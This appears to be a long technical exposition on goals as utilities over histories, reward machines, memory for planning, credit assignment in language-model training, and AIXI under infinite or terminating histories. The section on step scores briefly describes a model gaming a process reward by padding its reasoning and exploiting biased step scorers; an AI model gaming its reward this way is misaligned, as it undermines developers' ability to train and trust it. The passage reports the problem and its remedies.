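### Preferences over histories or over policies

Bowling and colleagues object to treating a goal as a ranking of policies. If the goal already specifies which policies are best, the agent only has to carry them out, which requires little of what we would call intelligence. If the goal is about histories instead, the agent still has to work out which policy serves it.

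Skalse and Abate look at policy rankings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. A reward must therefore also rank the imperfect policies correctly. This is a good test of a reward, but the ranking doesn't have to be the goal itself. Preferences between histories that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already rank the policies in every environment where runs have a fixed length.

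The account that Bowling and colleagues prefer assumes that preferences between finite histories can express every goal. This excludes the goal "take a infinitely often" before any axiom applies. The goal gives no reason to prefer one finite history to another, since either could still go on to contain infinitely many a's or only finitely many. The theorem also needs comparisons between histories of different lengths, but U2 doesn't determine whether half a day of punctual deliveries is better than a whole day with one late parcel.

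For runs that never end, Bowling and colleagues compare policies after every large enough number of steps. This rule also leaves some policies unranked. If one policy's running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, neither stays ahead. Preferences can thus be complete for finite histories but incomplete for policies.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue more generally in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, including completeness, and so can't treat happiness and justice, for example, as incomparable. They advise designers to keep using rewards but to know what they are giving up and consider other ways of describing goals.

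### Rewards as a language

Abel and Ho compare rewards to sentences, which have a form (syntax) and a meaning (semantics). They propose that rewards are the syntax of a goal, and that the preferences over policies these rewards produce are its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, just as a number in a utility function has none until we know the scale.

Two different rewards can therefore express the same goal. For example, the three sets of rewards for U2 that came from different reference policies arrive at different times but add up to the same totals. However, changing a reward carelessly can change the goal. In an example from Abel and Ho, someone training for a marathon adds a reward for running faster than the day before. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the runner earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again.

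Abel and Ho also give an example that supports the objection to treating goals as policies. A rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece in one situation, and the big piece and a small pink piece in another. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the big piece, past both small ones. If the goals are combined before a route is planned, the rat collects all three pieces.

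Their proposal also separates what a goal language can express from how easy it is to use. They list Markov rewards as less expressive than constraints or lexicographic goals but well suited to dynamic programming, a standard way of planning backwards from later steps. That is a good reason to use Markov rewards even when a richer language would describe the goal more directly.

I think preferences over policies depend too much on the environment to be the whole meaning of a goal. In a town where every road is a motorway that is either clear or jammed all day, expected utility is 3p under U1 and p under U2, so the two couriers rank all their options alike. On Abel and Ho's account, their goals mean the same thing in this town until someone opens a back road. The couriers' preferences over histories differ even before the road opens, because a U1 courier prefers two on-time parcels to none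 and a U2 courier doesn't care. But an account based on preferences over histories leaves out the dispatcher's 0.6 threshold, which is a goal about policies and not about any single day.

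## Planning and learning when the score depends on the whole history

A courier who wants every parcel to arrive on time must choose each road before the day's outcome is known. With three deliveries we can list every possible day, but with 20 there are over a million unfinished days to plan for, even if we record only whether each parcel was on time. Dynamic programming avoids such lists by working backwards from the end of the run. It requires a way to score the future from the current state alone, regardless of how that state was reached, and a utility function over whole histories may not provide one. The general fix is to add to the state whatever information about the past still affects the score.

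### Working backwards

Suppose that rewards are Markov and undiscounted, and that the state s includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. The best value the agent can get from s is

V(s) = max over actions of E[ r + V(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The planner starts with the states at the end of the run, where V is 0, and moves back one step at a time. Thousands of histories may lead to s, but the planner calculates V(s) only once, because the rewards already earned are the same whatever the agent does next.

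Under U2, the value for a courier on the back roads who has made two deliveries is 0.8 if both were on time and 0 otherwise. The state "two deliveries made" therefore has no single value. Averaging the two values wouldn't help, because the right weights depend on the courier's earlier choices, which a planner working backwards hasn't settled yet.

Adding one bit to the state, which records whether any delivery has been late so far, solves the problem. The reward is then 1 for an on-time final delivery if no earlier delivery was late, and 0 otherwise, which is Markov on the larger state. With 20 deliveries, 39 combinations of delivery number and bit replace about a million possible histories of an unfinished day.

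The bit can also change what the courier does. Suppose that before each of three deliveries the courier can take a toll road, which is on time with probability 0.9, or a free road, which is on time with probability 0.8. Each toll lowers the day's utility by 0.05. After a late delivery, the courier should always take the free road. If nothing has been late, the values are:

| Deliveries left | Toll road | Free road |
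|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.715 | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.715 − 0.05 = 0.5935 | 0.8 × 0.715 = 0.572 |

The best policy is to pay the toll until a delivery is late, which has an expected utility of 0.5935. A courier who knows the delivery number but can't remember whether an earlier delivery was late does best by paying every time, which has an expected utility of 0.729 − 0.15 = 0.579. The difference comes from tolls paid after a delivery has already been late.

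### Reward machines

Reward machines can supply this kind of memory. A machine reads a stream of events, moves between a few internal states, and outputs a reward with each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then carry the ore to a market without stepping on a trap. The machine needs five states: nothing found, equipment found, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and finished. Reaching the market earns a reward of 1 with gold and 1.1 with platinum.

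If the agent's state includes both its position and the machine's state, the reward is Markov again and standard learning methods work. The cost is a larger number of states. A map of 100 squares and a machine with ten states give 1,000 combinations, and a simple learner has to find out ten times over where each move leads. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, avoid the repetition with an algorithm called QR-Max. It uses the fact that the map works the same way whatever the machine's state:

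P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(q′ | s′, q)

Here q is the machine's state. If each square has four moves and the agent needs 50 trials of each, the simple learner needs 200,000 trials, while QR-Max needs 20,000 for the map and at most 1,000 observations of the machine. In tests on five maps with seven machines each, QR-Max needed ten to a hundred times fewer samples than rival methods. However, the agent must be able to see the machine's state.

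Sometimes the agent isn't given a reward machine and has to infer one from the rewards it gets. This is harder when rewards are random. If ore prices vary, two identical trips may earn rewards of 0.95 and 1, and no ordinary reward machine can output both after the same events. If the trips differed in some trivial way, the agent might add states to the machine to explain the prices. Corazza and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, let the machine output a probability distribution instead of a number. They show that only the average of each distribution affects the best policy. Their algorithm keeps a candidate machine and revises it only when a reward is too far from the average the machine predicts.

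This method works if the agent knows a limit on the noise, and if the range of one noisy reward never contains the whole range of another with a different average. For example, it can't handle one reward that is uniform between 0 and 1 and another that is uniform between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Carrying the return so far

Some goals depend on the past only through the rewards already earned. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study agents that maximise E[f(G)], where G is the return and f is some function. They add the return so far, which they call the stock, to the state.

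If the courier earns 1 for each on-time delivery, the stock is enough for U2. It needs more memory than the bit, since it can be 0, 1 or 2 after two deliveries, but it also works for the contract that pays for two parcels out of three. It doesn't work for U3, because the number of on-time parcels doesn't show whether the last one was on time.

Without the stock, according to earlier work that Ávila Pires and colleagues cite, dynamic programming can handle only exponential functions f. (The plain expected return is a limiting case.) The reason is that

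e^(k(x + y)) = e^(kx) · e^(ky)

so rewards already earned multiply the score of every continuation by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. Under most other functions, past rewards can change the ranking. With the stock, dynamic programming can maximise the expected value of any f, as long as runs have a limited length and rewards are undiscounted.

With discounting, the stock c becomes (c + r)/γ after each reward r, which expresses old rewards in the units of new ones. Dynamic programming then works only for goals that a change of units doesn't affect, such as "end with a total above 0". A designer who wants "end with a total above 5", which does depend on the units, can use the first goal and start the agent with a stock of −5.

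A planner can fail to meet even that goal if runs may last forever. Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. At every step, it can wait once more and still be able to get a positive total later, so a planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects the reward.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to reach various target scores in the video game Pong, choosing the target by setting the starting stock.

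Remembering the return so far is also enough to copy another agent's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that for any expert, even one that uses the whole history, some policy that sees only the state, the time and the return so far produces exactly the same distribution of returns. Memoryless policies can do much worse. In one three-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, every memoryless policy produces a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the expert's, measured by the smallest average shift in returns that would turn one distribution into the other.

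But the stock can take as much memory as the history. In the courier example, the discount factor of 0.1 gave each day a different return, so the stock records every delivery. Lazzati and Metelli limit the memory by rounding each reward to a multiple of θ. Over H steps, the stock then has about H/θ possible values, and the distribution of returns is off by at most Hθ. With 20 steps and θ = 0.01, there are about 2,000 values and the error is at most 0.2, on returns between 0 and 20.

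### The smallest sufficient memory

In all these methods, someone has to identify which part of the past matters, or the agent has to infer it from rewards. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) instead derives the memory from the agent's preferences. In its model, the agent chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods while an outside state changes at random. The agent's preferences may depend on the past, because of habits or changes in wealth, for example.

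Complete histories merge if they have the same utility. Working backwards, two unfinished histories of the same length merge if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same outside state.
- The person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.
- They still belong together after any further period that is the same for both.

Each group of merged histories is one state of the memory. If we apply the same procedure to the courier's deliveries, we get these numbers of groups:

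| Utility function | After one delivery | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 (number on time) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| U2 (all on time) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| U3 (last on time) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| At least two on time | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For U2, the two groups are "nothing late" and "something late", so the procedure finds the same bit as before.

Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation of the utility function. Any other such memory may draw extra distinctions between histories, but it can't merge histories that this one keeps apart. Choosing well can take less memory than evaluating whole histories. For example, a U1 courier can choose the best road without remembering anything. U1 still has the most groups in the table by the end of the day, because an early on-time parcel raises the day's total.

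The theorem requires several assumptions besides a fixed number of periods. Preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent. Consuming more now must be better if the utility of every possible future stays the same, and the amount consumed now must not change how the person ranks risky futures with given utilities. For every risky future, there must also be an equally good future whose outcome is certain. The courier's problem violates this last condition because no day whose outcome is certain has a utility of 0.512. The procedure still gives the right groups for eight histories, but Haskell's theorem doesn't guarantee this.

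To plan with the merged states, we also need every history in a group to leave the same options available. Two couriers who have both been late may rank all continuations the same way, but if one has run out of toll money, the state must include that too.

### Scores that depend on how often things happen

In a general-utility decision process, the score is a function f of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Exploring a building evenly is a goal of this kind, and so is matching another agent's pattern of behaviour. Researchers have mostly applied f to the average frequencies over many runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, apply it to the frequencies d in each run and then average:

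many runs: f(E[d])

single run: E[f(d)]

Suppose a guard robot should divide each night equally between two halls. If it tosses a coin at dusk to choose a hall and stays there until morning, it spends half its time in each hall on average, but every night it leaves one hall completely unguarded.

The single-run problem also needs memory. When the score depends on average frequencies, there is always an optimal policy that chooses actions with fixed probabilities in each state. But when the score depends on a single night, a robot that has already spent hours in the east hall should go west, so its best action depends on the past. Santos and colleagues prove that in some problems, policies that use both the time and the state do strictly better than policies that use only the state, and policies that use the history do strictly better still.

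A running tally of discounted visits is provably enough memory for a run that stops after a fixed number of steps. The tally is easy to update, but with a discount factor such as 0.9 it doesn't reduce the number of states. The weight each visit adds depends on when it happens, so every history has its own tally.

Finding the best single-run policy is NP-hard, even for some smooth and convex functions f. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target. The agent goes through the list and decides whether to include each number, and its score is the squared distance between its total and the target. It can get a score of zero only if the subset sum problem has a solution, so any fast general method for finding the best policy would also solve subset sum quickly.

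In practice, the agent needs a plan only for its current history. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current position, chooses an action, and then searches again from wherever that action leads. The method needs a simulator of the environment. With 4,000 simulations per step, it beat the best policy for average frequencies on eight of nine test problems and roughly tied on the ninth. On the task of copying another agent in a game about crossing a frozen lake, it cut the error from 0.05 to 0.02.

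Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, add caution. Their example is a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may break down for good on the way into one of them. A cautious robot alternates between the other two. The paper ranks policies by

(1/β) · ln E[exp(β × cost)]

where a larger β gives more weight to bad results. For any fixed β, this gives the same ranking as expected utility with U = −exp(β × cost), so the goal is still a utility function over histories. The same tally is enough memory, and the tree search approaches the best policy as the number of simulations grows. On a grid where the robot could get stuck, raising β from 0.001 to 1,000 increased the average cost from 0.167 to 0.30 but lowered the worst cost in 128 runs from 0.93 to 0.48.

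### One score for a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it chooses each token based on the text so far. Its state therefore already includes the history of the text, so designers don't need to add a bit or a stock to it. But developers often give the model just one score, at the end. In mathematics and programming, this is often an outcome reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), which is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then has to assign credit for that score among thousands of tokens.

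Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on this problem. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes the simplest approach. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and every token in an answer receives that answer's score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so tokens in correct answers each get 0.75 and tokens in wrong answers each get −0.25.

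A sound step in a wrong answer therefore counts against the model. Much of this error cancels out over many answers, because a step that makes no difference appears in both good and bad ones. But longer runs add more noise. An answer to an easy mathematics problem may take 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a difficult competition. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower with 100 turns than with one.

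Other methods estimate the value of an unfinished answer. PPO, also used for the coin game, trains a second network, called a critic, to forecast the final score. Each token's credit then depends on how the forecast changes, much like the rewards derived from a reference policy. Accurate critics are hard to train on long texts. Instead of using a critic, VinePPO has the model finish the same partial answer several times and averages the scores. If six of ten continuations succeed when started before a step, but only two of ten succeed when started after it, the step probably did harm. This method requires generating much more text.

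*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes GiGPO, a comparison method for agents that needs less computation. It groups runs that passed through identical states and compares what followed. This has the same weakness as planning for U2 without the bit. If the final score also depends on events before the shared state, the runs differ in more than their next step.

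### Scoring the steps as well

Developers can also score intermediate reasoning steps directly, usually with a separate model (a process reward model) that judges each one. This gives the model being trained much more feedback per answer. Zhang reports that SPRO, which scores a step by how much the chance of a correct answer falls without it, made training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO.

Step scores can change the goal, as rewards for captures can in chess. Scores based on changes in a forecast of the final result leave the goal unchanged, but scores for the quality of each step may change it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each sound step earns 0.1. A wrong answer with 15 sound steps then earns 1.5, while a correct answer with four earns 1.4, so the model can score higher by padding its reasoning than by getting the answer right.

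PURE, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, addresses this by valuing a partial answer by the lowest score among its remaining steps instead of their sum. Adding good steps can't raise the minimum, so the model can't use them to make up for an error. The courier's scores differ in the same way. If on time counts as 1 and late as 0, U1 is the sum of the three entries and U2 is the smallest.

The scorer can also be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the checker is trustworthy, but learned step scores may be biased or badly calibrated, and a model in training can exploit those errors. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* cites a test in which specially trained step scorers did worse than suitably prompted general language models on material unlike the scorers' training data. That paper therefore uses a general model, without further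 training, to score steps, and adds these scores to the credit from the final result.

Training a step scorer from final results alone brings back the original problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that training the scorer requires knowing which steps caused the result, but finding those steps requires a good scorer. It addresses this by learning both together.

For agents that act on the world, even unlimited records may not be enough to tell which action is better. We can restate a mathematical example from Zhang with two tools. A server is equally likely to be in either of two states, and an agent always picks a tool that works in the current state, so it always succeeds. The records include the tool and the success but not the server's state. They would look the same whether tool A works in both states and tool B in only one, or the reverse. Yet choosing A over B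 raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by the same amount in the second. To tell the two cases apart, developers have to restore the server to the same state and try both tools. They can do that with a saved copy of a test server, but they can't restore a customer who has already read the agent's email to their earlier state.

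## Histories that never end and histories that may stop early

Planning backwards starts from the end of the run, so it can't be used when the run never ends. Over endless runs, some utility functions have no best policy, and others leave every policy without a definite expected utility. An agent that considers every possible program as a model of its environment also has to assign utilities to runs that stop partway.

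### The agent that always waits

Suppose an agent can act once, at any step it likes. A history in which it acts at step t has utility 1 − 1/t, and a history in which it never acts has utility 0. Acting one step later is always better, so no policy is best.

The agent could choose, at each step, the action that keeps the highest utility within reach. In Mennen's (2012) example from *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, acting at step t fixes the utility at 1 − 1/t, while waiting keeps every value below 1 within reach. The agent therefore waits at every step and gets 0.

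Mennen's fallback is to accept a small shortfall. An agent willing to lose 0.01 can decide at the start to act at step 101, which gives about 0.9901. But it has to keep to that decision, because if it chose again at step 101, a plan to act at step 201 would also be within 0.01 of the limit, and it could go on postponing.

Looking only a short way ahead can have the same result. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next one. The reward for acting is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 the agent plans to act at step 2, but at step 2 it also counts the 3/4 available at step 3, so it puts off acting again and never collects a reward. A best plan exists at every step, but the agent fails because it judges plans by a different pair of steps each time. With a constant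 discount factor of 0.9, acting at the first four steps is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 from the start, so the agent plans to act at step 3, and it does so because it still prefers to when that step arrives.

### How continuity restores a best policy

As the agent acts later and later, its utility approaches 1 and its behaviour approaches that of an agent that never acts, which gets 0. A continuous utility function has no such jump, because histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. If there are also finitely many actions and observations, a best policy always exists:

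1. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest value that policies can approach.
2. There are only finitely many ways to behave at the first step, so infinitely many of these policies agree on it. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do at the second step after every possible observation, and so on. Together, these shared choices define a limit policy.
3. For any number of steps, some policies far along the sequence agree with the limit policy for that long. By continuity, their expected utilities are close to that of the limit policy, which must therefore attain the highest value.

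The second step depends on a property called compactness. The waiting agent's policies have this property, and their limit is "never act", so it is the third step that fails.

Continuity doesn't guarantee an optimal policy if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number n at the first step and gets utility 1 − 1/n. Its utility is continuous because the first step determines it, but no choice is optimal because a larger n always gives more.

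Continuity is also not always necessary for a best policy to exist. The proof requires only that utility does not drop in the limit, and "never take b" meets this weaker condition. Demski's button does not meet it, but still has a best policy, which is to press the button immediately.

Lattimore and Hutter prove along these lines that a best policy exists for discounted rewards. They also state this for undiscounted rewards if the expected future reward under each policy shrinks to zero over time. That condition is too weak, because the agent that gets 1 − 1/t meets it but has no best policy. This agent has nothing left to earn once it has acted, and it earns nothing if it never acts. The proof works if future rewards shrink at a common rate for all policies, as they do with ordinary discounting.

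### Utilities without a limit

An expected utility is a sum, and a sum with infinitely many terms may not converge. If hypothesis k has probability 1/2ᵏ and would give a utility of 2ᵏ, each hypothesis adds 1 to the sum, so the sum is infinite.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that an agent with broad enough beliefs and an unbounded utility function always has this problem. He makes four assumptions:

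- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every program that returns an observation after any sequence of actions.
- Some computable function gives a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities. For example, the i-th program on a list might always have a probability of at least 1/2ⁱ.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's observations.
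- A program can confirm, from finitely many observations, that utility is at least some number, and there is no limit to the numbers it can confirm.

De Blanc considers the third assumption the most questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is undefined. In both cases, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

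The proof relies on the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Any program that prints a number N can be turned into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it observations worth at least N. This conversion is mechanical, so a computable function gives a lower bound on the new environment's probability. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many environments have a probability times utility of at least 1, and the sum can't converge.

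More evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit all the evidence so far. They also ignore the agent's actions, so they affect every policy. Cancelling the terms that two policies share doesn't make the difference between the policies converge, because there are also environments that give the enormous payoffs only after one action, and others that give them only after another.

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, De Blanc (2007) had already proved a simpler version, in which the agent feeds a single number into an unknown function and its utility depends on the output. In that setting, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge exactly when the function is bounded.

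A bounded utility function is also the simplest remedy in the later paper. If there are finitely many actions and observations, every continuous utility function is bounded, so continuity, which guarantees a best policy, also prevents this failure. However, when utility is bounded, large gains eventually add very little. For the cautious courier whose utility was 1 − (½)ᵏ after k on-time parcels, all the parcels after the tenth together add less than 0.001.

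Another remedy is to consider fewer environments. In the forum thread *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant proposed an unbounded utility function with a finite expected value. Others replied that the example left out some computable environments that fit the data, so it changed the theorem's premises without refuting it. Such priors are easy to construct. If the n-th environment has probability 1/2ⁿ and never offers utility above 1.5ⁿ, the expected utility is at most 3. But the agent then rules out environments because they offer too much utility, regardless of the evidence for them.

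De Blanc's remaining suggestions are a utility function that no program can compute and one that depends on more than observations, to which the theorem doesn't apply. His example of an uncomputable function scores a sequence of observations by the length of the shortest program that generates it, though it is hard to see why anyone would want to maximise that score. The score has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite if the i-th program has a weight of 1/2ⁱ, because a program early on the list can't generate a sequence that takes a long program to describe.

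### AIXI

De Blanc's theorem was aimed at agents like AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, including environments with chance in them. Each environment ν starts with the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore has 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI adjusts the weights as observations come in, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward over the whole mixture. The rewards are bounded, so its expected utilities converge.

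*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI sets the upper limit on one formal measure of intelligence, the expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI is still not the best agent in every environment. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an example with two environments. In one, choosing 1 at the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and choosing 0 leads to no reward. In the other, the results are reversed. Any agent that doesn't know which environment it is in gets no reward in one of them. Hutter claims that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some.

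No program can compute AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* by supposing that one could. An environment could then run that program to predict the agent's actions, giving no reward as long as the agent acts as predicted and a reward of 1 at every step after it first departs from the prediction. AIXI gives this environment some positive weight w. As AIXI follows its policy and receives no reward, it learns to expect less than w from continuing, while departing is worth at least w. It would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

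Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI can use any continuous utility function instead of rewards. For infinite histories this works much as before, and the compactness argument shows that a best policy exists. The difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only finite histories.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A program can print the first thousand observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, because that would solve the halting problem. A mixture of all programs must therefore include the ones that stop printing.

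Suppose that 90% of the weight is on a hypothesis that gives two possible next observations a probability of ½ each, and 10% is on a hypothesis that has nothing more to predict. The mixture gives each observation a probability of 0.45. These add up to 0.9, so 0.1 is missing. Mathematicians call such a belief a semimeasure. It is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of all the continuations of a history may add up to less than the probability of the history itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard way to account for the missing probability, which is to assign it to an extra symbol outside the usual list of observations.

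The bookkeeping leaves open how good the extra symbol is. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the question with what they call a perilous environment. At every step the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but with a chance of ½ the run ends before the payment arrives. Step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the weights add up to 1. An agent that always takes action 1 never risks the end of the run, and gets

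1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

The value of always taking action 2 depends on how we interpret the lost probability.

### Lost probability as death

If we take the end of the run literally, the agent gets no further observations and takes no further actions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this as the agent's death. Finite histories are then complete outcomes and need their own scores, usually the sum of the weighted rewards received before the end.

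An agent that always takes action 2 receives its payment at step t only if the run survives t risks in a row, which has a probability of 1/2ᵗ. Its expected utility is

Σ (1/2ᵗ) × (1/2ᵗ) × 2 = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

This is less than 1, so the agent does better by always taking action 1.

Martin and colleagues prove that losing probability in this way is equivalent, for an agent that maximises expected reward, to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. That 0 affects what the agent does, even though nobody chose it. Suppose we subtract 3 from both rewards, so that action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is now worth −2. Always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, because on average the agent receives only a third of the total weight before the run ends. The agent therefore now prefers action 2, which may kill it. More generally, Martin and colleagues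 show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, and seeks it if all its rewards are negative.

This looks odd because adding a constant to every reward normally changes nothing. With a utility function over histories, adding the same constant to the score of every complete history, finite or infinite, still changes nothing. But subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the score of a long history more than that of a short one, so it produces a different utility function.

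Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous.

Their other results concern how AIXI estimates its risk of death. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe environment and an otherwise identical one with a 10% risk of death at every step. The probability of surviving 20 steps is about 0.12 in the risky environment and 1 in the safe one, so after 20 steps the weight on the risky environment falls from 50% to about 11%. This happens even if the risky environment is the real one, because only death would be evidence for it. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk on the path it follows shrinks to zero.

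AIXI becomes overconfident only about risks it takes, so it need not conclude that it could survive anything. If one action is safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, and so never gets evidence that jumping is harmless.

### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation, in which the run continues but the hypothesis no longer predicts what happens in it. The belief is then consistent with many complete probability distributions, which differ in how they spread the lost probability over infinite continuations. A set of distributions like this is called a credal set if it is closed and convex. A cautious agent can choose the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

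The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, gives this lowest value directly. If utilities are never negative, it is

∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards

Here ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that the belief guarantees to histories with a utility of at least b. Probability lost after some finite history counts towards it only if every continuation of that history has a utility of at least b. For an ordinary probability distribution, where nothing is lost, the integral is the usual expected utility. (Wyeth and Hutter add a second term for negative utilities.)

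In the perilous environment, suppose that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. If the predictions stop, the worst continuation pays 1 at every remaining step. An agent that always takes action 2 receives exactly t payments before the predictions stop with a probability of 1/2^(t+1). These payments are worth 2 − 2/2ᵗ. The remaining steps have a total weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the worst continuation adds 1/2ᵗ, for a total of 2 − 1/2ᵗ:

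| Payments received | Probability | Score as death | Score as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 7/4 | 15/8 |
| t | 1/2^(t+1) | 2 − 2/2ᵗ | 2 − 1/2ᵗ |

Averaging the last column gives

Σ (1/2^(t+1)) × (2 − 1/2ᵗ) = 2 − (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

where the sum starts at t = 0. The Choquet integral reaches the same figure in layers. The agent is guaranteed a utility of 1. It has a probability of ½ of getting at least the next ½, a probability of ¼ of getting at least the next ¼ after that, and so on:

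1 × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + … = 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value rises above 2/3, but it rises far enough to reverse the choice, since always taking action 1 is still worth 1. The agent has become bolder even though it assumes the worst, because the worst case is now a reward of 1 at every step, and action 1 could never have given more than that.

Much therefore depends on which rewards we count as possible. If the lowest possible reward is m, always taking action 2 is worth

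2/3 + 2m/3

which is greater than 1 only if m is above ½. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards brings the value back down to 2/3, and the agent returns to action 1, even though the environment never pays 0. On the other hand, subtracting 3 from every possible reward no longer changes the choice. Every history now has infinitely many steps, so each total falls by the same 3, and the two policies are worth −2 and −5/3.

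### When the two readings agree

Whenever the smallest possible reward is 0, as in the example with 0 on the list, the worst continuation of any finite history adds nothing to the rewards already received. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the usual value of a policy under the death reading.

For other utility functions, the readings agree if each finite history has the same score as its worst infinite continuation. The death reading covers more goals because it also allows other scores. For instance, a designer could add a bonus for runs that end at a particular place, which a Choquet integral over infinite histories can't express. The utility function must still be continuous, which now also requires that the scores of longer and longer initial segments of an infinite history approach the score of the whole.

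The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can print a rising series of estimates that approach it, without ever showing how close they are. AIXI's beliefs have this property, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something, which raises the probability of the histories it supports. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a continuous utility function is never negative and is lower semicomputable, its Choquet integral and the highest value any policy can achieve are also lower semicomputable. Each new prediction replaces the worst continuation of a history with something at least as good, so the estimates never need to be lowered.

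Under the death reading, estimates of a policy's value may have to be lowered, even if a program can compute the score of every finite history. The probability that a run ends at a particular point is the probability of reaching that point minus the probability of continuing past it, and new predictions can raise either one. If ending there has a high score, the estimate falls when a program outputs a continuation after a long delay. Negative rewards cause the same problem, because they make an early end better than any continuation.

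The advantage is smaller than it sounds because an earlier result by Leike and Hutter needs only estimates that converge, whether they rise or fall. They found a way to approximate a nearly optimal version of AIXI with a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a final one, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

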